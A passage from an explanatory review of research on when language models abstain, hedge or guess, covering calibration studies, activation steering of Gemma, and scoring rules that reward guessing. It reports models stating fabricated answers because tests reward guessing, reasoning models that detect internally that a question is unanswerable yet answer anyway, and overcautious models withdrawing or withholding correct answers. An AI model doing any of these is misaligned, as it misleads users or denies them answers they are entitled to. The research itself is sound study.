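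On questions about places, training lowered Ministral's share of correct answers from 44% to 32% but raised its score from −12.0 to 4.8. With 32% correct, that score means it answered at most 27% of the questions wrongly and left at least 41% unanswered. So Ministral had also learned to abstain, but it gave fewer correct answers as a result.

Gemma did the opposite on other kinds of questions. After training, it got more of them right (36%, up from 25%), but it also answered many it had previously declined. Ellinger and Groh compared its answers before and after training, ranking a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer. Under one way of judging detail, the untrained model's response ranked higher in 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of these training had replaced an abstention with a wrong answer. Teaching a model to be vague can therefore make it less likely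 to say "I don't know". Under the same ranking, generic answers like "an author" still ranked above every model's answers more often than below them, with or without training.

### Editing long answers

Abstaining wastes more when an answer contains many claims, because only a few may be doubtful. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, had GPT-5.4 answer 2,280 prompts and split its answers into 11,705 claims. They compared withholding whole answers, deleting doubtful claims, and replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones where possible. Their percentages imply these counts:

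| Method | Claims supported by the evidence | Unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 10,804 | 901 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,236 | 129 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,690 | 133 |
| Make vaguer or delete | 10,935 | 150 |

All three methods removed more than 80% of the unsupported claims. Withholding whole answers also removed about 3,600 supported claims, while deleting individual claims reduced their number by only about 100. Making claims vaguer increased the number of supported claims, because some unsupported claims became true once they lost a detail. But most of the benefit came from judging claims one by one, since the figures imply that the edited answers contained only about 260 vaguer versions, equal to 2% of the original number of claims.

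Coarser answers may help more when the original answers contain more errors. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, tested five models on two sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. They measured the information left in an edited answer by how far each claim narrows down the possibilities. Making doubtful claims vaguer gave a better trade-off between errors and information than deleting them, by up to 36% on a measure that covers all levels of strictness. Their example is Google's Bard chatbot, which wrongly said in 2023 that the James Webb telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Without "very first", the claim would have been true and still worth making.

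Vaguer claims can also become pointless. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, trained a model to rewrite claims to a requested level of confidence. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, it wrote "in the year 1994", but at a higher confidence level it wrote "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". Simply prompting a model to be less specific often gave "someone" or "something". Jiang and colleagues also report that their method lets a small model beat GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA, but they changed the grading to accept less specific answers, so this doesn't show that the small model's answers were as useful.

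### Saying "probably"

A model can also keep the detail and add a hedge. This loses no correct answers, and readers can decide how much risk to take. But Jiang and colleagues point out that it is unclear what probability "likely" stands for, and that "I think there is an 80% chance" may describe the model's confidence without matching how often it is right. A hedge also doesn't show which part of an answer is in doubt. "Probably March 10, 1879" could mean that the day, the month or the year is uncertain, as Ellinger and Groh note, whereas "1879" shows exactly how much the answer claims.

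To get around some of this, *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) proposes having the model give each claim in a long answer its own confidence between 0 and 1. A user can then drop the claims that fall below a level she chooses, much as an investigator could with the witnesses' confidence ratings in Brewer and colleagues' experiments.

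## Whether language models can tell what they know

Confidence ratings help a user sort a model's claims only if the model is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, credits *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) with showing that language models can distinguish the questions they answer correctly from those they don't. But a model could make this distinction well and still answer every question, or abstain on the wrong ones. More recent experiments therefore test whether models also use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

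### The same questions with and without an option to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, ran a two-phase experiment much like Koriat and Goldsmith's. They turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, some of which were easy to rule out. For example, "Golden Gate" is one of the options for who received an engineering award in 2010. In the first phase, each model had to answer 1,000 of these questions. In the second, it got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

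The researchers measured confidence in the first phase, before the option to abstain could affect it, as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. These probabilities were much too high, so the researchers scaled them down to match the model's share of right answers on another 1,000 questions.

The table shows the results as percentages of all questions, except for accuracy, which is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

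| Model | Forced report, correct | Free report, correct | Free report, wrong | Free report, abstained | Free report, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 71.4% |

Kumaran and colleagues report higher accuracy for Gemma (60.5%) and Qwen (73.1%), but those figures don't match their own counts. They also tried a Llama model, which abstained on only 4% of the questions, and left it out of the analysis.

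By skipping questions, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, lost 337 right answers and avoided 229 wrong ones. Skipping the same number at random would have lost about 361 right answers and avoided about 205 wrong ones. The other models also did little better than chance, and none of the four saved more than about 31 right answers out of 1,000 compared with random skipping.

These are net figures, because the models answered the questions again in the second phase. On 18% of the questions, GPT-4o's first-phase answer was no longer its top choice among the four real options. Some of the missing right answers may therefore have become wrong answers.

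### Did GPT-4o know which answers were right?

GPT-4o's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, so poor monitoring probably doesn't explain this result. Kumaran and colleagues measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Like gamma, the AUROC measures resolution, and scaling all the probabilities up or down doesn't change it.

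They report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o where they describe the scaling of its probabilities, but their supplement gives only 0.75 for the 1,000 questions in the experiment. They don't explain the difference. The lower figure seems safer to use here because it comes from the questions on which GPT-4o later abstained.

GPT-4o abstained more often when its confidence was low. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. But abstention fell only gradually as confidence rose. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o would abstain 73% of the time at a confidence of 57%, half the time at about 77%, and still 27% of the time at 97%.

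### GPT-4o compared with students

The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study are a useful comparison because they got almost exactly the same score on their forced recognition test. Their free-report figures come from the group that lost as much for a wrong answer as it earned for a right one.

| | Forced report, correct | Free report, accuracy | Free report, quantity | Right answers given up, per 100 questions | Wrong answers avoided, per 100 questions |
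| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 16 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 69.1% | 30.0% | 34 | 23 |

Students lost about half as many right answers as GPT-4o and avoided more wrong ones. To see whether monitoring or control explains the gap, we can estimate how well each would have done by answering only the questions they were most confident about. We assume that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, as in Higham's model. The students' gamma of 0.68 then corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.84. If they had given the same number of answers but chosen strictly by confidence, their accuracy would have been about 85%. Their actual accuracy was 84.4%, so they used nearly all the information in their confidence.

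The same calculation for GPT-4o gives an accuracy of about 82% with the lower AUROC and 94% with the higher one. Its actual accuracy was 69.1%, and skipping questions at random would have given 63.7%. GPT-4o thus achieved less than a third of the improvement possible from using its confidence to choose which questions to skip. Its monitoring may have been somewhat worse than the students', but most of the gap seems to come from control.

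This is a rough estimate, and the two tests differed in ways that could affect the comparison. The students earned and lost money, and they had just rated their confidence in the same answers, which they almost never changed. GPT-4o had no payoffs and no record of its earlier answers. Its prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry", which suggests a high penalty for mistakes. That could explain why it abstained so often, but a stricter criterion for answering should also have made it more accurate, as it did for the students who faced a tenfold penalty.

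The prompt also included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. This may have done more harm, because GPT-4o could have abstained on the chance that no option was correct, even when one seemed much more likely than the others. A similar warning made adult witnesses skip questions almost at random, so they withheld right answers as well as wrong ones.

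Lucky guesses also inflate the number of right answers that GPT-4o lost by declining questions. Random guessing among four options would have got about 142 of the 566 declined questions right, or about 283 if GPT-4o could usually rule out two options. Many of the 337 lost answers may therefore have reflected only partial knowledge. That doesn't explain why accuracy rose so little, though, because dropping guesses should raise accuracy.

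### A second kind of confidence

GPT-4o's control may be loose partly because its abstentions also follow a much worse signal, its verbal confidence. After the first phase, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions of its confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60 for the four models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities.

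Yet for every model, the verbal ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. For GPT-4o in the second phase, the two measures predicted abstention about equally well. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models evaluate their answers by more than how strongly they favor one option. That may be true, but a model that relies on such an evaluation will abstain on the wrong questions if the evaluation is poor.

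Gemma seems to have a different problem. Its probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.63 for telling right answers from wrong ones on the test questions. By the bell-curve calculation, even strict use of them would have raised its accuracy only from 57% to about 60%. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on Gemma's activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a prompt, taken just before it answered. The classifier's AUROC was 0.59 at best, so this method found no hidden information about which answers were right that Gemma was failing to use.

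The same activations did predict when Gemma would abstain in the second phase, well beyond what both confidence measures could explain. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this extra information is. It came from how Gemma processed the answer options, but it wasn't simply how evenly the model spread its probability among them.

### Steering Gemma towards or away from an answer

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention or is only correlated with it. They did this by changing Gemma's activations directly, a technique called activation steering. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred a real option to abstaining, and 25 on which it preferred one only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the two sets differed in confidence but not in correctness. They then subtracted the average activations for the second set from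 those for the first to get a direction that should represent high confidence.

They then gave Gemma 500 other questions, adding this direction to its activations to raise its confidence or subtracting the direction to lower it. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28%. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

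| Steering | Abstained | Accuracy | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 20% | 14% |
| High confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 50% | 43% |

The last two columns follow from the others. As steering made Gemma more willing to answer, it gave about 30 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Steering therefore greatly changed how often Gemma answered but did little to help it choose the questions it could answer correctly. In the terms used in research on people, it shifted the response criterion without improving resolution.

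Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability between abstention and the real options, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. They conclude that confidence drives abstention. The experiment clearly shows that something in these activations drives abstention, but it is less clear that this is confidence in the answer. The researchers built the steering direction from how much Gemma preferred answering to abstaining, using a prompt that already offered the option to abstain. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose the fifth option. The 67% estimate has a similar weakness, because the change in probability that supposedly explains abstention includes the probability of abstaining.

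### Telling a model how sure it must be

In the fourth phase, the prompt included an explicit confidence threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The instructions were to estimate silently how likely the model's answer was to be right, give the answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose "5" to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The prompt no longer included the statement that some questions might have no right answer.

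GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, so it could follow the instruction to some extent. But each ten-point increase in the threshold raised its accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points. The earlier warning therefore can't fully explain why GPT-4o lost so many right answers for such a small gain in accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues also estimated the threshold at which each model would abstain half the time, given its confidence in the first phase. For a model that followed the instruction exactly, this threshold would equal its confidence. At 80% confidence, the thresholds were about 46% for GPT-4o, 54% for Gemma, 67% for Qwen and 76% for DeepSeek, so all four were too cautious. GPT-4o was even further off at lower confidence, with the fitted formula giving a threshold of only about 10% at 60% confidence.

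DeepSeek came closest on average, but its decisions were the least consistent. According to its fitted curve, when it was 80% confident, it would abstain about one time in eight at a threshold of zero and answer about one time in three at a threshold of 100%. Setting a threshold for DeepSeek would therefore produce roughly the right amount of caution over many questions, but not reliably on any single question.

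The first version of this prompt had little effect on Gemma. It abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases, and 13 of these made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the one that made it abstain every time. It gave the same instructions in slightly different words, for example "should your confidence be above" the threshold instead of "if you are more than" that percentage confident.

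With the new wording, Gemma followed the threshold more consistently than any other model. If Kumaran and colleagues had stopped after the first prompt, they might have concluded that Gemma couldn't follow it. But their choice of paraphrase favors Gemma's result, because they picked the one that worked best at the highest threshold. Following the threshold more consistently also doesn't make Gemma's confidence any more informative about which answers are right.

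### Twenty models asked to keep or withdraw their answers

Cacioli tested 20 newer and older models in a way that avoids the problem of changing answers. Each model had to answer first, then choose whether to keep or withdraw that answer and whether to bet on it. The 524 questions cover six kinds of task, including learning made-up words, judging factual claims and comparing numbers.

His main measure is the "withdraw delta", the share of wrong answers a model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. A model that withdraws 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones has a delta of +40 points. A delta of zero means withdrawing is unrelated to correctness. Applying the same subtraction to the net figures above gives about +50 for the students in the recognition test and +10 for GPT-4o.

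Cacioli describes three profiles:

- Blanket confidence: the model keeps at least 95% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Four Gemini models and a Qwen reasoning model fit this profile on every task.
- Blanket withdrawal: the model keeps at most 10%. Only DeepSeek R1 did this. It withdrew 91–99% of its answers on the five main tasks, although on four of them every answer was right.
- Selective sensitivity: the delta is at least +15 points. Eight models reached this on average, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +39, Claude Haiku 4.5 at +32 and Qwen Coder 480B at +31.

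The other six models didn't fit any of the profiles on average. Cacioli considers blanket confidence consistent with monitoring without control. But a model that keeps every answer might equally be unable to detect which ones are wrong, and its decisions alone can't distinguish the two. The delta also doesn't measure how many right answers a model withdraws. A model that withdrew 40% of its wrong answers and no right ones would also have a delta of +40.

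Cacioli's data support the claim that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it picks out its own mistakes. He also makes a stronger claim, that ranking the models by withdraw delta nearly inverts their ranking by accuracy. GLM-5 came first in accuracy and ninth in delta, while Haiku came thirteenth in accuracy and second in delta. But a real inversion would produce a strong negative correlation, and he reports a correlation of +0.16 between accuracy and the average delta, calling the two "approximately independent".

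The exact ranking is not very reliable. Each model answered each question only once, and accurate models made very few mistakes that they could withdraw. Sonnet's delta on the number task was +93, but its score there implies that only two of its 88 answers were wrong. Without that task, its average would fall from +39 to about +26. The profiles also depend on the choice of cut-offs. GLM-5 missed the selective group by 0.4 points, and moving the cut-offs by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models.

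Six questions about made-up words included tempting wrong answers. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on each one. These questions seem to have misled the models the way deceptive questions misled Koriat and Goldsmith's students.

In the sixth task, before answering, models could take a hint for half the credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli takes this to show that Sonnet can judge its answers afterwards but doesn't regulate its behavior beforehand. But answering directly earns more than taking a hint whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet scored 91% on this task, so answering nearly everything directly was probably the best policy.

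Larger models weren't consistently better at telling what they knew. On the task of judging factual claims, the delta rose with size among three GPT-5.4 models, from +17 to +28, but fell among three Qwen models, from +30 to +11. It hardly changed among three Gemma models.

### What happens inside a model that should abstain

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it answer when it should abstain. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Half of the test questions were unanswerable, either because nobody could know the answer or because the passage supplied with the question didn't contain it.

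Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The researchers took the highest score among words that could begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that could begin a reply like "I don't know". They call the difference the commit-abstain margin. When it is positive, the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

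The margin was generally higher for answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had a good deal of information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was also positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

A language model processes text in layers, and the components of each layer add their output to a running total. This let Nguyen and colleagues break the margin down into contributions from individual components. To find which components mattered, they gave each one an adjustable weight, tuned the weights to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and checked which weights resisted change in either direction. About 5% of the components mattered in a typical model.

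Components that favor answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favor abstaining. The push towards answering builds up over roughly the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstains. Later components then counteract it, but often too weakly, so the model answers even though it contains signs that the question is unanswerable.

When the researchers moderately amplified the abstention components, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 30% to 20%, but the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32% to 42%. Like the steering of Gemma, this mostly made the models more cautious in general.

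Amplifying the components worked less well than training a small separate network to decide from their contributions whether the model should answer. With this network, the share of answerable questions that were wrongly declined fell from 32% to 13%, and the overall accuracy of the decisions rose from 69% to 81%. Half of the questions were unanswerable, so these figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions that received an answer also fell, from about 30% to 25%. A change of criterion alone can't reduce both kinds of error, so the models must have contained useful information that their own decisions didn't fully use.

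This is encouraging for abstention on unanswerable questions, but it may not carry over to answerable questions that the model gets wrong, which Nguyen and colleagues didn't study. It may be easier to detect that a passage lacks a fact than that a recalled birthday is wrong. The SimpleQA results for Gemma fit this concern, since its activations gave little indication of which answers were wrong, although that model was larger and the test was of a different kind.

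### Models that know but don't act on it

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, found a similar gap between models' confidence and their effort. Before trying each problem, nine models rated from 0 to 1 how likely they were to solve it, and afterwards they rated how likely their answer was to be right. Models with higher ratings on a problem were more often right, but they didn't consistently reason for longer on problems they rated themselves less likely to solve. In this paper, acting on confidence means trying harder or trying again, and the models had no option to abstain.

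Cao and colleagues then trained a separate program on 100 problems to decide from the ratings when Claude Sonnet 4.6 should try again. If Sonnet made several attempts, its final answer came from comparing them. On 1,859 hard problems in science, programming and images, this raised the share of right answers from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per problem. Making four attempts at every problem and combining them reached 53.7% at nearly twice the cost.

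Extra attempts may account for much of the improvement. In a smaller test on 100 problems, one attempt got 44% right, the full method 47%, and random retries with the same average number of attempts 45.7%. With only 100 problems, these differences are far too small to show that the ratings helped. How well the method works also depends on the model. Sonnet was the only one of the nine models whose ratings both distinguished right answers from wrong ones and roughly matched its actual success rate. Gemini 3 Flash distinguished them well but was badly overconfident, though a learned cut-off can largely correct this. The ratings Gemma 4 gave before solving a problem were close to useless.

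Sonnet's ratings might also be useful for abstention. Its first attempts were right 16% of the time when it reported low confidence, 36% at medium and 67% at high. Declining the low-confidence problems would remove about five wrong answers for each right one, although a third of the high-confidence answers would still be wrong. Cao and colleagues found that Sonnet's ratings varied over five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem, so it seems to have been better at recognizing a hard problem than at noticing that a particular answer was wrong.

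## Why models guess and what a prompt can change

When a model answers despite internal signs that it shouldn't, Nguyen and colleagues describe the failure as one of control, not knowledge. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed a two-part explanation for such answers. First, pretraining produces a model that makes some things up, even if all its training text was true. Second, later training could correct this, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing.

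### Errors from error-free text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text well. A model could avoid ever being wrong by saying "I don't know" to everything or by only repeating its training text word for word, but it would predict new text poorly. A good predictor has to give some probability to statements it hasn't seen, and some of these will be false.

To estimate how many, Kalai and colleagues imagine using the model to sort statements into true and false. Half of the statements are true and half are random errors. The model counts a statement as true if it gives that statement a probability above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. They prove that

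error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (number of true statements / number of possible errors) − δ.

The error rate is the share of statements the model generates that are false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often real text contains them.

Both subtracted terms are usually small. For each person, there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one. Pretraining also tends to shrink δ, because a model that gave too much probability to the statements above the cut-off could predict better by scaling that probability down. If a model misclassifies 10% of statements, at least about 20% of the statements it generates should therefore be false.

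Both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false statements. If a false statement is above the cut-off, the model gives it enough probability to generate it fairly often. If a true statement is below the cut-off, it gets too little probability, and a calibrated model gives most of the remaining probability to false statements because they far outnumber true ones.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't read. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 people's birthdays appear only once. By Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. About 20% of the birthdays a calibrated model states will then be for such people, and nearly all of those will be wrong.

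Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. The model learns how often writers give that reply to a given kind of question, which has little to do with whether the answer was in its training text. People who write about a birthday, for example, usually know the date.

The theory doesn't explain every fabrication. Models have often invented references, although the theory predicts they seldom should, because books and articles are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does. Some errors disappear when a model uses a better method. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, correctly answered 1.

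*Innovation* (2026) points out a limitation of Kalai and Vempala's earlier theory, on which this one builds. That theory defines a fact as anything the source of the training text could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it states a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors. It still assumes that the training text contains no errors, though real text has some, which should only make models worse.

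The result also applies only to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make anything up. So pretraining can explain where fabrications come from, but not why finished chatbots still produce them.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

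Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The model that abstains when unsure scores 60. The model that guesses scores about 72 and gives about 28 wrong answers. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives each reply to a real user's request a score out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that adding a few tests for fabrication will help much while the main tests reward it.

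Their remedy is to write a confidence target, *t*, into each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. This is the payoff formula for human witnesses turned around, so that the examiner picks the threshold and works out the penalty. For the question with a 30% chance:

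| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for guessing | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | Guess |
| 25% | 1/3 | +0.07 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | Abstain |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −6.00 | Abstain |

Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, and so have some tests of models. But if the instructions don't state the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, so its score depends partly on whether its usual caution happens to suit that penalty. If the instructions do state it, the same model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how cautious it is.

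### What happened when the stakes were stated

In the follow-up paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this idea on four leading models. They call a question with stated scoring an "open rubric". They first used SimpleQA's ordinary questions, without mentioning scoring, and tried the safeguard described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the scores they report.

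| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed between two and four wrong answers for every correct one it lost. That is a net benefit if wrong and correct answers matter equally, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would rank every model lower for using it.

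The researchers then stated the scoring in the question. When a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained, all four models did better, even without the safeguard. Their net scores (correct minus wrong, per 100 questions) rose from 43 to 46 for Gemini, 5 to 18 for GPT-5, 2 to 22 for Grok and 7 to 14 for Claude. A prompt can therefore improve the balance of right and wrong answers. Adding the safeguard raised the scores further.

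With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They nearly always abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often and would have scored higher by declining every question.

When the instructions said there was no penalty and told the models to make their best guess, Claude's share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%. It had been withholding about nine correct answers per 100 questions. The other three models gained at most one percentage point.

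GPT-5-mini changed the most. With the ordinary questions, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its usual caution lost it 5.8 correct answers per 100 questions, about 27% of those it could get by guessing, and avoided 56 wrong ones, about 73%. In Koriat and Goldsmith's recall test, students who lost as much for a wrong answer as they gained for a right one gave up about 19% of their correct answers and avoided 78% of their wrong ones, so the model screened its answers almost as well as they did. The ordinary questions included no instruction to abstain, so the model must have learned this caution in training.

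### Does grading really cause the guessing?

Models that know more will have less need to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that no model will ever reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, since a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards a guess when the search fails.

A more serious objection is that users rarely state a penalty. A model could learn to follow stated targets perfectly and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without stated scoring are closer to real use. Such questions could also test whether a model can judge how much a mistake would matter, for example that a wrong weight limit for an elevator is worse than a wrong acronym. But examiners would then have to agree on how bad each mistake is.

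How much leaderboards influence developers is also uncertain. The mathematics shows that leaderboards reward guessing, but the experiment tested whether a safeguard raises scores, not whether companies would adopt it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it got fewer SimpleQA questions right than the older o4-mini, so a slightly lower score doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a more cautious model. Training rewards probably matter more because they change the model directly.

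### Severe penalties that models ignored

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether a warning could make up for training that never rewarded abstention. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The prompt offered one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and deducted 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. A control prompt mentioned no points.

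| Test | Questions | Abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Close to zero at every penalty |
| MedQA | 1,273 | None, from any model at any penalty |
| GPQA | 448 | GPT-4o: 4.9% with no stated penalty, 20.8% at 100 points. DeepSeek-Chat: 1.6% and 10.9% |

The MedQA result covers about 70,000 answers, of which 6% to 36% were wrong, depending on the model. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, even a model with 6% wrong would lose about five points per question on average, while a model that declined every question would lose nothing. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

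The GPQA results suggest a weaker conclusion than Mohamadi and colleagues' claim that prompts can't override training. On these harder questions, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from about 22 to 93 out of 448, so it could respond to a penalty when its answers were more likely to be wrong. It gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. On the easier tests, the models may have been too confident in most of their wrong answers to withhold them.

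The prompt's instruction to "provide an answer" that maximizes the expected reward may also have discouraged abstention. Gemma's response to a confidence threshold depended heavily on small changes in wording, and this experiment used essentially one wording for each test.

In one transcript, DeepSeek-V3 was told that Adrien earned 30% more than Lylah, that his $40,000 salary later rose by 40%, and that their salaries "increased simultaneously". It was asked for their total salary after the rise. The model noted that Lylah's increase was unclear and wrote that "I don't know" was safest because of the five-point penalty, but then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues count this as wrong. But if both salaries rose by 40%, which seems the natural reading, the answer is right. Some of the remaining errors on GSM8K may likewise come from faults in the questions or the answer key, which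 a model could not avoid by being more cautious.

### Questions with missing information

Every question in these three tests had an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some had false premises or no known answer. Others lacked a necessary detail, such as a question about how much of a drug prescribed per kilogram to give a dog, without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* counts a reply as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out the problem, which covers more than the don't-know answers discussed so far.

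The models recognized nearly all the questions as unanswerable in a set about things nobody knows, but almost none in a set of medical cases with missing information. Larger models were hardly better. Llama abstained about as often with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. The drop also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve a problem, the reasoning models often invented it. Letting them reason at greater length improved their accuracy on answerable questions, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse.

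Their reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not state it.

The best evidence that rewards cause models to guess comes from Tülu 3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Training on example replies and people's preferences mostly improved abstention, except when a question lacked necessary context. The final stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers and gave nothing for abstaining, reduced abstention. This is what Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts, although the evidence comes from only one family of models.

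A prompt describing when a model shouldn't answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models. Kirichenko and colleagues report no significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. But precision can stay the same while a model declines more questions it should have answered. For example, if a model declines 40 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones without the prompt, and 80 and 10 with it, its precision is 89% both times, but it declines twice as many answerable questions with the prompt.

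### Newer models

Models have improved a lot on obscure facts since these tests. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on an earlier version of that page, where Fable 5.1 scored 43.

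Combining these net scores with other published figures gives an estimate of how each model's replies divide up. For the two older models, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the share of correct answers and the hallucination rate. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the estimate can only be a range, based on its net score and the fact that it wasn't among the top three for correct answers.

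| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
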